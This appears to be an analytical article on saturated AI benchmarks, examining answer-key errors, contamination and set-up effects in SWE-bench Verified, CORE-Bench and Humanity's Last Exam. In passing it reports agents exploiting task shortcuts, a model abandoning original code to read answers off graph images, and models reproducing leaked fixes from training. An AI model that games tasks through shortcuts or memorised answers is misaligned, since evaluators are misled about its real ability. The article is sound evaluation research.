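These shares don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain a few more. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives an earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate.

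OpenAI's other reason was exposure to the tasks during training. The tasks come from public code, which also includes the fixes programmers eventually made. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter that the task description doesn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

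To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so it is hard to say how much exposure raised scores. But the whole six-month gain is only 30 tasks, so even a modest effect could account for much of it.

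### Why the ceiling is below 100%

If a share e of a benchmark's reference answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 1 − e. With 5% errors, the ceiling is 95%. A model that gets 99% of the sound questions right then scores about 94%. About five-sixths of its lost marks come from faulty questions, so the score understates how much of the test it has mastered. HLE also has wrong reference answers, though its critics and organisers dispute how many.

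A model can score above the ceiling set by errors in the answer key only by matching some of those wrong answers. It may make the same mistake as the question's author, guess the option marked correct, or have seen the answer in training. A higher score near the ceiling can therefore be a sign of contamination.

If the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were all unsolvable, the maximum score would be 83.6%. OpenAI calls these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model could exceed that limit by passing some of them. This makes a score near the limit ambiguous. A model that passes 404 of the 500 tasks scores about 81%, whichever tasks it passes. If none of those passes are on faulty tasks, it has solved 97% of the other 418, which looks like mastery. If 31 of them are, it has solved only 89% of the others and still has considerable room to improve.

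### What CORE-Bench could still measure

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can get the code behind a published research paper to run and then report a result from it. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how quickly the benchmark saturated. About a week after its makers published results for Claude Opus 4.5 in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them the same model did far better in Claude Code. They confirmed this, corrected a few grading errors and declared the benchmark solved.

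In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked what the high scores meant instead of retiring the benchmark. They read agents' logs with the help of a language model and found faults in 31 of the 45 tasks. Fifteen tasks had errors, such as a reference answer that gave the lowest value on a graph when the question asked for the highest. Twenty allowed shortcuts, such as guessing the label of a blue line from a plotting program's default order of colours. Four tasks had both problems.

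The team could hardly have found these faults earlier, because older agents usually got stuck installing incompatible software before a shortcut or a wrong reference answer could matter. Saturation can therefore be a good time to audit a benchmark, since few failures remain and those may come from faults in the benchmark itself.

The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten, for a total of 39. The best agent solved all of them and several others missed only one, so faulty tasks had not caused the saturation. This is better evidence of mastery than exists for GPQA Diamond, though the benchmark tests a narrow skill with few tasks. For an agent that solved 38 of the 39, the 95% confidence interval runs from 87% to 99.5%.

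Nadgir and colleagues also tried 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, which the original benchmark had not covered. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100%, so the skill seems to carry over to new fields. The team reports that the top five were statistically indistinguishable, but this is very weak evidence that they perform equally well, because the √n formula it used would not distinguish an agent that solved all 19 tasks from one that solved 11. If two agents were equally good, the probability of a gap that large would be about 0.3% under an ordinary exact test.

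Other differences between the agents remained visible:

- **Cost**: GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.
- **Confidence**: five agents passed 93% of repeated runs but gave an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.
- **Which tasks they solved**: Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, yet the two set-ups had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks.

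The team then tested whether an agent helps people reproduce results from papers. Five researchers made 25 attempts with an agent and 25 without, across 20 papers. Attempts without the agent took 2.1 times as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit. The researchers had co-written the study and knew when they had an agent. The study also measured only time, not whether the reproduced results were correct. A potential user can still learn something from this comparison that another accuracy score near 100% would not show.

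### When set-up effects exceed the gaps

As models approach the ceiling, the gaps between their scores shrink, but many set-up effects do not. A token limit or a strict grader causes some otherwise correct answers to be scored as wrong, and a better model has more correct answers that can be affected.

Suppose a token limit makes model A lose 3% of its right answers but doesn't affect model B. If A would otherwise score 60% and B 40%, A drops to about 58% and stays far ahead. If they would otherwise score 94% and 92%, A drops to about 91% and falls behind. The same fault in the set-up changes the ranking only on the saturated test.

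CORE-Bench is an extreme example. Its top five agents were within one task of each other, but GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a graph in 56% of CORE-Agent runs and 1% of Codex CLI runs. It often did this after abandoning the original code, and such answers were right only about half the time. But Opus 4.6 got the top score of 100% in CORE-Agent, so the scaffold does not work badly for every model.

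A software update can change a score more than the choice of model does. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130, where it ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as many tokens. Readers couldn't have identified the cause from a table that listed the model and the harness but not the harness version.

SWE-bench Verified had the same problem. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and Epoch's main chart no longer shows the older results. Set-up also affects scores on SWE-bench Pro, the newer benchmark that OpenAI recommends, where changing the scaffold shifted Claude Opus 4.5's score by about twice the spread among the top six models.

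### Harder subsets

The easiest remedy is to drop the questions that models already solve. Artificial Analysis did this with the physics benchmark CritPt. It ran seven leading models five times each on the 70 problems and removed the 30 that all seven had solved every time. The remaining 40 form the hard subset in its index.

Removing the problems that all seven models solved lowers their scores and spreads them out, but adds no information about those models. Suppose one model solves 56 of the 70 problems (80%) and another solves 52 (74%). Without the 30 problems that every model solved, they have 26 (65%) and 22 (55%) of the remaining 40. The gap grows from 6 points to 10, but a question-by-question comparison of the two models gives the same result. The benefit of the smaller test is that it is cheaper to run.

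The selection can change the result for other models. A new model that solved 28 of the removed problems and 26 of the rest would trail the first model by two problems on the full test but tie with it on the subset. The subset would omit the new model's two failures on problems that are easy for the others. Artificial Analysis still runs and reports all 70 problems, so readers can check for this.

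The selection rule is also very strict. If each of the seven models had a 98% chance of solving a problem in any one attempt, all 35 attempts would succeed only about half the time. Some nearly solved problems will therefore have stayed in the subset by luck.

Like adversarial filtering, this method tends to keep faulty questions. OpenAI's audit found that most of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 could not solve consistently were faulty, and someone who wanted a hard subset of the benchmark might well have chosen those tasks.

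### Refreshed questions

Writing new questions deals with contamination better than using a subset of the old ones. When Artificial Analysis revised its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, it removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones. The test shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000. The company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, which is the main drawback of refreshing a test. Running a few older models on the new version would show how the two sets of scores relate.

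Fresh questions don't guarantee that a benchmark will distinguish between the top models. LiveBench updates its questions regularly, but of the benchmarks in the table above, it still had the smallest gap between top models relative to its standard error.

Lower scores don't guarantee that a benchmark can separate the leading models. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced AIME 2025 and two other tests in its index, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder. The top three models on the new version scored 50, 49 and 48. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced two agent tests with harder versions meant to separate the leading models better. By August the top score had risen to 63, so the room for higher scores was already shrinking.

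Keeping questions private stops developers from training on the answers, though a private test can still saturate if models become good at its tasks. The September update raised private material from 20% to 40% of the index's weight. Private questions would have helped with training exposure on SWE-bench Verified, but not with its faulty tests. Keeping questions private also makes faults harder for outsiders to find.

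### Larger tests

Akhtar and colleagues recommend adding more questions to benchmarks, among other changes. To distinguish two models that score 94% and 92%, a test would need about 1,250 questions if their results were independent, or about 630 in a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. More questions reduce sampling noise, but they don't correct errors in the answer key or a set-up that favours one model.

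Making a test harder can have the same effect as making it longer. On the S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues, a small difference in capability changes the score by an amount proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the score. Dividing this by the usual standard error shows that a test's power to separate two similar models grows with

√( n × s(1 − s) )

By this measure, GPQA Diamond's 198 questions at a score of 94% are equivalent to about 45 questions at 50%, if the curve is equally steep for both tests. The benchmark had therefore lost more than three-quarters of its effective size.

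The newer tests are hard but short. Five of the nine tests in the current Intelligence Index, which carry 55% of its weight, have 100 tasks or fewer. Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 66 tasks, would separate models slightly better at a score of 50% than GPQA Diamond does at 94%. CritPt, with 40 problems, would separate them slightly less well than GPQA Diamond. Repeated runs help somewhat, and some of these tests grade each task on many separate points. But a test of 40 to 70 tasks can replace a saturated one without ranking the leading models more reliably.

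## Whether the reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam are right

HLE has 2,500 questions, which makes its scores more precise than those of most hard tests, with a standard error of only about one point. The main dispute is over its answer key. Audit estimates of the share of reference answers that are wrong or contested range from 15% to 29%, and one team certified only 27% of the questions without changes.

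### How the organisers built the exam

Phan and colleagues used prizes to attract experts. The pool was $500,000, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

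Contributors supplied a question, a reference answer and a rationale explaining the answer. The adversarial filter tested questions on models from late 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. In the first round of review, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees scored each question and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and some of the reviewers chose from the questions that had scored well. The public exam now has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep others private to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones.

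Reviewers did not have to verify the whole rationale if that would take more than five minutes, though some probably spent longer anyway. Many HLE questions would take a specialist far more than five minutes to solve, so a reviewer could approve such a question without knowing whether its answer was right.

The rule makes sense given the workload. Reviewing 13,000 questions twice, at five minutes per review, takes about 2,200 hours, while solving them all twice, at an hour per solution, would take 26,000. Solving only the final 2,500 questions twice would have taken about 5,000 hours, which is a lot of expert time but might have been feasible for a project with a $500,000 prize pool.

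The exam also changed after its release. According to an early abstract on Scale Labs, it had 3,000 questions. The organisers later removed some and replaced some of those with questions from a backup pool, so any error rate applies to a particular version of the exam.

### Why the filter concentrates errors

Adversarial filtering can raise the share of faulty questions because it removes mostly sound ones. Suppose 3% of 10,000 submissions have a wrong reference answer, and the filter keeps 97% of these but only 10% of the sound questions. It then keeps 291 of the 300 faulty questions and 970 of the 9,700 sound ones, so 23% of the remaining 1,261 have a wrong reference answer.

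In general, if a share e of submissions is faulty, and the filter passes a share f of the faulty questions and a share s of the sound ones, then

share faulty after the filter = e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × s)

The share of remaining questions that are faulty depends heavily on s, the fraction of sound questions that the models failed. If the models had failed half of the sound questions, only 6% of the remaining questions would be faulty, but if they had failed 5% of the sound questions, 38% would be. Using stronger models in the filter therefore makes the answer key less accurate, unless the human checks also improve.

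Contributors to HLE could have been right 97% of the time and still left the reviewers with a serious problem. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts HLE reports had wrong answers, and 97% of those got through, they would account for about 2,000 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%. This estimate is rough because nobody knows the true starting rate, and the attempts may include several versions of the same question.

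Review can reduce the share of faulty questions again. If reviewers were half as likely to accept a faulty question as a sound one, the share would fall from 23% to 13%. But a reviewer with five minutes may not be able to tell them apart, because both come with a confident explanation and an answer that no model gave. The prizes didn't help either. An author normally has a reason to recheck an answer when every leading model disagrees with it, but here a question could be entered only if the models disagreed.

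### What each audit counted

FutureHouse found errors in HLE while testing its literature-searching agents on the biology and chemistry questions. In July 2025 it reported that the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only questions in these subjects conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

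The margin of 3.7 points matches one standard error for a sample of about 150 questions. If FutureHouse meant it as a standard error, the 95% interval is roughly 22% to 36%.

A literature check can flag a correct answer as wrong if the paper is mistaken or describes slightly different conditions from those in the question. It can also miss a wrong answer if no paper discusses the point. This is a risk with HLE because its question writers were supposed to avoid questions that a quick search could settle.

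Phan and colleagues later revised their paper to include their own audits. They report an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam and 18% for a subset in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed.

That change in the counting rule matters because careful experts sometimes object to a good question. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly object to 4% of sound questions, independently of one another. Then 11.5% of sound questions will draw at least one objection, but only 0.5% will draw two or more. A one-dissenter rule therefore catches more real errors but also produces many more false alarms. The rule also brings the organisers' figure within FutureHouse's wider interval, so the two groups may disagree more about how to count flawed questions than about the questions themselves.

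Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions for HLE-Verified, which they released in February 2026. Outside experts judged each question's problem, answer and rationale separately. Several leading models made eight attempts at each question, and the team compared their answers with the reference answer. Internal experts then passed 668 questions, requiring positive evidence that both the problem and the answer were sound.

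For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections that kept the question's original aim, and more were generated with models. Internal experts chose one of the proposals or combined them, which produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, and the team recorded the source of doubt for each and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

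About half of the 1,832 questions that failed the first stage still had fully valid reference answers. Zhai and colleagues preferred to lose a good question rather than keep a bad one. Many repairs also changed only the rationale, which the grader never uses.

Their test results suggest how many repairs could change a score. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions where the team repaired the problem or the answer, and just under 10 on the whole text-only test. The repaired questions must therefore make up about 26% of that test, and the results for four other models give the same share. Artificial Analysis counts 2,158 text-only questions in HLE, so about 560 were repaired. That is still a large number, but it includes changes to notation and wording as well as corrected answers.

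Which questions ended up among the 689 uncertain ones depended partly on the experts the team had. The team tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so doubtful questions in the humanities and engineering went straight into the uncertain group. Of the mathematics questions that failed the first stage, reviewers found 60% of the answers valid and 37% invalid, leaving few uncertain. In physics, they confirmed fewer than 30% of the answers, and most of the rest were uncertain.

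*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of the reasoning behind models' answers, found a lower error rate among HLE's physics questions. It closely reviewed 99 of them and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible, a rate of about 16% (95% interval about 10% to 25%). The sample covers only text questions that have exact answers and need several steps of physical reasoning, so the rate may differ for questions that test simple recall.

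| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Answers in conflict with the literature | 29% ± 3.7 |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole exam | Expert disagreement | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Expert disagreement | 18%, or 25% with one dissenter |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | Incorrect or physically impossible answers | 16% |
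| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Whether experts could confirm the problem and answer | 27% sound, 46% repaired, 28% uncertain |

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the audits counted different things and covered different subjects. Every audit except HLE-Verified counted faults in the published questions or objections to them. HLE-Verified counted the questions its team could confirm, so a question that nobody on the team could judge lowered its figure for sound questions even if it was not wrong. For the exam as a whole, a rate of wrong answers below 10% is hard to reconcile with any of the audits, and a rate of 50% would require most of the uncertain questions to be wrong.

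### A disputed question about speculative decoding

One of HLE's computer science questions is about speculative decoding, a way to make language models generate text faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a larger target model checks them all at once. If the draft model gave a token the probability P(draft) and the target model gives it P(target), the program accepts the token with probability

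min(1, P(target) / P(draft))

The question asks for the expected acceptance rate in a sanity check that uses the same model as both the draft and the target model. The two probabilities are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the program accepts every token. Models that apply the formula will answer "exactly 1", but HLE's reference answer was "less than 1".

The author's reason was that computers round numbers. The processor multiplies a matrix by a vector when the model drafts one token at a time, and multiplies two matrices when the model checks several tokens together. These routines round differently, so the probabilities they produce can differ very slightly, as they can between processors.

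If the model gives a token a probability of 0.500 when drafting and 0.499 when checking, the program accepts it 99.8% of the time. If the checking probability is 0.501 instead, the formula caps the acceptance rate at 100%. Rounding can therefore lower the average but never raise it above 1, so a real program may well report slightly less than 1.

Zhai and colleagues changed the reference answer to exactly 1, arguing that the original confused a theoretical property of the algorithm with a side effect of the hardware. If the question is about the algorithm, 1 is the better answer, and most textbooks would agree. But engineers run sanity checks on real programs, and the question's writer apparently wanted to test whether a model knew about the rounding. The revised question may no longer test that.

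A better repair would change the question. It could specify exact arithmetic, which would make the answer 1, or ask what an engineer would observe on a particular processor, where the answer could be slightly less than 1. As the question stands, a model can understand speculative decoding perfectly and still be marked wrong, which may be how the question got past the filter.

The audits would probably classify this question differently from one another. A literature check would find that the reference answer conflicts with published descriptions of the algorithm, which give 1. A panel of experts might disagree among themselves. HLE-Verified counts the reference answer as wrong, and someone who agreed with the question's author would consider the question hard but fair.

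Other repairs are less debatable. In one mathematics question, the reference formula did not match direct counts for small cases. In a chemistry question, incorrect molecular masses made it impossible to satisfy the equation in the problem. A medical question described complete paralysis of one of the nerves that move the eye, and the reference answer placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem.

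Zhai and colleagues sorted faults into 19 categories. In every subject, most of the faults in reference answers were plain errors rather than vague or incomplete answers. The share was lowest in chemistry, at about 71%, and highest in biology and medicine, at 97%. The faults in problem statements were more varied. In computer science, 95% of the faulty statements had errors in notation or formatting, and a capable model might still interpret these problems correctly.

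### Effects on scores and rankings

Faulty questions can make every model's score wrong and still leave the models ranked correctly. Zhai and colleagues tested this by running models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. They ran each question five times, using HLE's recommended prompt and each model's default decoding settings. The scores are in percent.

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified | Gain |
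|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 9.1 |

Every model gained between about 8 and 11.5 points, so the original scores would have badly misled anyone judging how close models were to expert level. No model overtook another, so a reader checking whether GPT-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 would have reached the same conclusion from either version.

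The stable order is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the models' original scores were far apart. Apart from the tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen, only Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 were within 3 points of each other. The repairs also narrowed some gaps. DeepSeek was 5.1 points behind Qwen on the original questions but only 1.8 behind on the repaired ones. A shift of that size could easily change the order among models released within a few weeks of each other.

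The paper gives Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen the same original scores, 30% on the whole test and 14.2% on the questions that needed repair. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. The gains in the paper's text also differ slightly from those in its table. For DeepSeek, for example, the text gives 10.8 points. These differences are too small to cast doubt on the overall rise.

On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, and the scores rose by 30 to 40 points. The last column of this table is calculated from the other scores, assuming that the repaired questions make up 26% of the test.

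| Model | Repaired questions, original form | Repaired questions, corrected form | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | 24% |

Repairing the faulty questions helped Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 least, because they had already matched about a fifth of the original reference answers. If the faults had only deprived models of marks they deserved, the strongest models should have gained most. Strong models may be better at guessing what a garbled question was meant to ask. They may also have seen HLE's published answers, including some of the wrong ones.

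After repair, these questions are also much easier for most models than the rest of the test. Grok solved 43% of them but only 24% of the others. The filter would produce this gap, because a fairly easy question could get past it only if its answer key was wrong. Once the key is corrected, models' correct answers are counted. The uncertain questions also lower scores on the rest of the test if some of their reference answers are wrong. A third possible explanation is that the repaired answers lean towards what models tend to say, which would be a problem for HLE-Verified.

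### Effects on calibration error

HLE also measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The prompt requires a confidence with every answer, and a well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Calibration error measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy.

HLE's official code sorts a model's answers by confidence and divides them into groups of about 100. For each group, it subtracts the share of right answers from the average confidence. It then squares these gaps, averages them with larger groups counting for more, and takes the square root:

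calibration error = √( Σ (n_g / N) × (confidence_g − accuracy_g)² )

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. In one group of 100, its average confidence is 90% and it gets 50% right, a gap of 40 points. In the other 100, its average confidence is 60% and it gets 30% right, a gap of 30 points. The calibration error is the square root of (1,600 + 900) / 2, or about 35 points.

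Wrong reference answers make a model look more overconfident than it is. If 20 of the "mistakes" in the more confident group were right answers the key rejected, that group's true accuracy is 70%, and the calibration error falls from 35 points to about 25 with no change in the model's confidence.

Zhai and colleagues found that calibration error fell for all seven models. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's error dropped from 63 to 28 points and DeepSeek's from 70 to 28. Across the whole test, the reductions ranged from 7 to 10 points.

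The improvement in calibration is not independent evidence that the repairs are correct. When a model is overconfident throughout, its accuracy and calibration error add up to roughly its average confidence. For GPT-5.2 on the repaired questions, this sum was about 77 before repair and 80 afterwards, and it was similarly steady for the other six models. The models' confidence therefore barely changed, and calibration improved mainly because more of their answers matched the new key. Any new key that agreed more often with confident answers would have the same effect, even if it were wrong.

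The models also remain overconfident after the repairs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest calibration error on the whole test, and its error fell only from 40 to 32 points, while Grok's fell from 73 to 63. Even with the uncertain questions still in the test, errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain most of the overconfidence that Phan and colleagues reported.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that auditors could use low model confidence to find faulty questions. Average confidence on questions with a faulty problem statement rose by 2 to 11 points after repair, depending on the model. This makes sense because a model can detect a missing condition or a contradiction in a question. Confidence is less useful for finding wrong reference answers, because the model is never shown them.

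### Objections to the repaired answers

Alibaba develops the Qwen models and produced HLE-Verified, so it had an interest in the results, but they show no sign that it favoured its own model. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the whole test, less than the seven-model average of 9, and went from a tie with Claude Opus 4.5 to just behind it. On the repaired questions, its gain was almost exactly average. The paper lists Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-Plus as an eighth tested model but omits it from the table of scores.

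The other auditors had a stake in the results too. FutureHouse builds agents that lose marks when a reference answer is wrong, and HLE's organisers have a reputation to protect. These interests are a good reason to compare audits from different groups. It is reassuring that the organisers' own audits found so many disputed questions.

The role of models in the repairs is a more serious concern. In the first stage, the experts could re-examine a question if several strong models consistently failed it. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a wrong reference answer that the models also give. Even if every repair were correct, the search would tend to find errors whose correction raises scores.

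Models also took part in the second stage. They proposed repairs, and the team's prompts told a model to choose between three candidates or reject them all, then told a model to audit the result. An unsure expert may find it hard to ignore an answer that several models agree on. The final answer could then reflect a mistake the models share, and similar models would later get credit for repeating it.

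As precautions, Zhai and colleagues prompted the models to leave an answer empty if unsure, had human experts make the final decisions, and did not treat agreement among models as proof. The clear-cut repairs also show, independently of any model's output, that many of the original answers were wrong. But the precautions don't show how often a model's suggestion influenced an expert.

The narrow range of scores on the repaired questions fits this concern. The seven models score from 43% to 52% on these questions, compared with 24% to 48% on the others. The range would be narrow if several models had already agreed on the repaired answers, because most models would then get those questions right. It would also be narrow if the repaired questions were a mixture of easy and extremely hard ones, which the filter might have left behind. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

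An experiment could test whether seeing the models' suggestions biased the experts behind the new key. New experts would solve a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing the models' answers, the old key or the new one. If they matched the new key about as often as the experts who had seen the suggestions, the concern about bias would largely disappear. A sample of 100 questions would be enough to detect a large bias and would cost far less than a second full audit.

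The organisers argue that experts disagree about difficult questions even when the questions are sound. In medicine, for instance, two competent specialists may weigh the same evidence differently. This is a fair objection to treating every disagreement as an error, and the speculative decoding question shows how an unstated assumption can cause a dispute.

However, a contested reference answer does some of the same damage to a benchmark as a wrong one. HLE's organisers asked for questions with one clear answer that a grader could check. If a fifth of specialists would reject the reference answer, the question doesn't meet that standard, even if its author turns out to be right. A model that gives the other defensible answer gets no credit, and readers can't tell from the score whether it lacked knowledge or preferred a different interpretation.

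### HLE-Diamond

HLE's organisers have since released HLE-Diamond, a public set of 1,000 questions, and announced it on the exam's website. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis describes the set as the result of cleaning and refining the original questions with input from research communities.

That description is much less detailed than the one for HLE-Verified. It omits how many experts checked each question, how much of each solution they worked through, whether they could see models' answers, and how many reference answers they changed. The smaller set is likely to be cleaner than the original, but without these figures it is unclear by how much.

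Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba certified only 668 of the original 2,500 questions without changes. If all 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond come from those 2,500, at least 332 of them are ones the team did not accept as written, so HLE-Diamond's makers must have either repaired questions or used a more lenient standard. Many of these questions may now be fine, since HLE-Verified contains another 1,143 that experts considered repairable.

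HLE-Diamond also has a larger share of questions with images. It has 272, or 27%, while the original had about 340, or 14%. If its makers added no new questions, they kept about four-fifths of the image questions and only a third of the text-only ones. FutureHouse and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* audited only text questions, and the before-and-after scores for HLE-Verified also exclude images. There is therefore less outside evidence on errors in image questions, which HLE-Diamond uses more heavily.

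Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores on HLE and HLE-Diamond, partly because its older HLE results cover only text questions. A model that can't read images has to answer all 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond from the text alone. A higher score on HLE-Diamond than on HLE could come from a better answer key, an easier selection of questions or a better model.

A fairly small audit would show a lot about how reliable HLE-Diamond's new answer key is. If independent experts fully solved 60 randomly chosen questions and found no wrong reference answers, the error rate would be below about 5% with 95% confidence. If they found nine wrong answers (15%), HLE-Diamond would have about the same problem that Phan and colleagues reported for the original exam.

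## What a high score on Humanity's Last Exam shows

In early 2025 the best score on HLE was 8%, by OpenAI's o1. Phan and colleagues measured 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.7% for GPT-4o. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Models improved a great deal in under two years, but the o1 and Fable scores are not directly comparable because o1 had no tools. Many of the scores published in between also come from different sets of questions.

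### The scores since 2025

| Date | Model | Score | Questions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8% | Full exam | No |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | Text-only | No |
| Autumn 2026 | Top of the organisers' leaderboard | 54.8% | Full exam | No |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | HLE-Diamond | No |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | HLE | Yes |

The best evidence of progress is the organisers' leaderboard, where Phan and colleagues run every model on the full exam with the same grader. The best score on that leaderboard has risen by 47 points. The other 19 points, from 54.8% to 74.2%, come from some mix of a newer model, the tools and the way Anthropic ran the test.

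The leaderboard treats two models as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Five models scoring from 44.3% to 46.5% therefore share second place. The rule is cautious because it requires a gap of almost 4 points, while an ordinary test of the difference would require about 3.

The starting score was low by design, because the adversarial filter had removed exact-answer questions that o1, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet could answer. About a quarter of the exam is multiple choice, with five or more options per question according to Epoch AI, so random guessing on those questions would earn up to 5% of the total score. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below 5%.

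The 8% is therefore a poor measure of how well models answered expert questions in 2024. About 57,000 submissions failed the filter, presumably because at least one model gave the expected answer. Even allowing for repeat submissions and lucky guesses, models could answer plenty of questions that specialists had written to be too hard for them, and the exam excludes those questions.

Models have also become better at judging their own answers, though unevenly. In 2025 every model that Phan and colleagues tested had a calibration error above 70 points. The current leader's error is 39 points and the runner-up's is 20. If both are overconfident throughout, the leader's average confidence is about 94% and the runner-up's about 66%. A user who needs to know which answers to check might reasonably prefer the runner-up, even though it scores 8 points lower.

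### Why the figures do not form one series

On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60% on HLE-Diamond without tools. Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on HLE with tools. Because the questions and the access to tools both differed, the 14-point gap does not show how much this minor update improved the model.

Zoom created its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly because other lists mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only questions, which tend to be higher. The leaderboard warns that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give a wrong answer when asked for the best HLE score.

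Image questions cause a further problem on HLE-Diamond, because Artificial Analysis counts all 272 of them even for a model that can't read images. If such a model answered 50% of the text questions and 5% of the image questions correctly, it would score about 38%, 12 points below its text-only score. That score is fair for someone who needs a model to read diagrams, but it would mislead anyone comparing how well two models reason.

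The exam's questions also keep changing. In September 2026 the organisers released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a copy of the exam that they had been correcting for a year with help from outside experts. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. Correcting wrong answers should raise scores and adding harder questions should lower them, so a score on HLE-Rolling means little without the version's date. Moving private questions into the exam leaves fewer for checking whether models have overfitted to the public ones.

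Two HLE scores labelled "with tools" may also come from quite different tests, because the label can refer to different tools. A web search can find a missing fact, while a code interpreter only helps with calculation. For the physics benchmark CritPt, for example, Artificial Analysis gives models a code interpreter but no internet access.

A score can include answers from two models. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity questions and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this happened on 9% of HLE questions in its June test, in which Fable 5 scored 53%. Opus 4.8 scored just under 46% by itself. If it did equally well on the questions it took over, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would have scored about 49% with the blocked questions marked wrong.

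That would still have been the highest score on the exam. The choice mattered more on other tests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's standing fell significantly where evaluators counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

By August, Artificial Analysis listed the same combination of models at 55.5%. It switched graders that month, which may explain the difference. It has since moved the original exam to its list of legacy benchmarks, so future independent scores will mostly be for HLE-Diamond.

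### What the organisers claim for a high score

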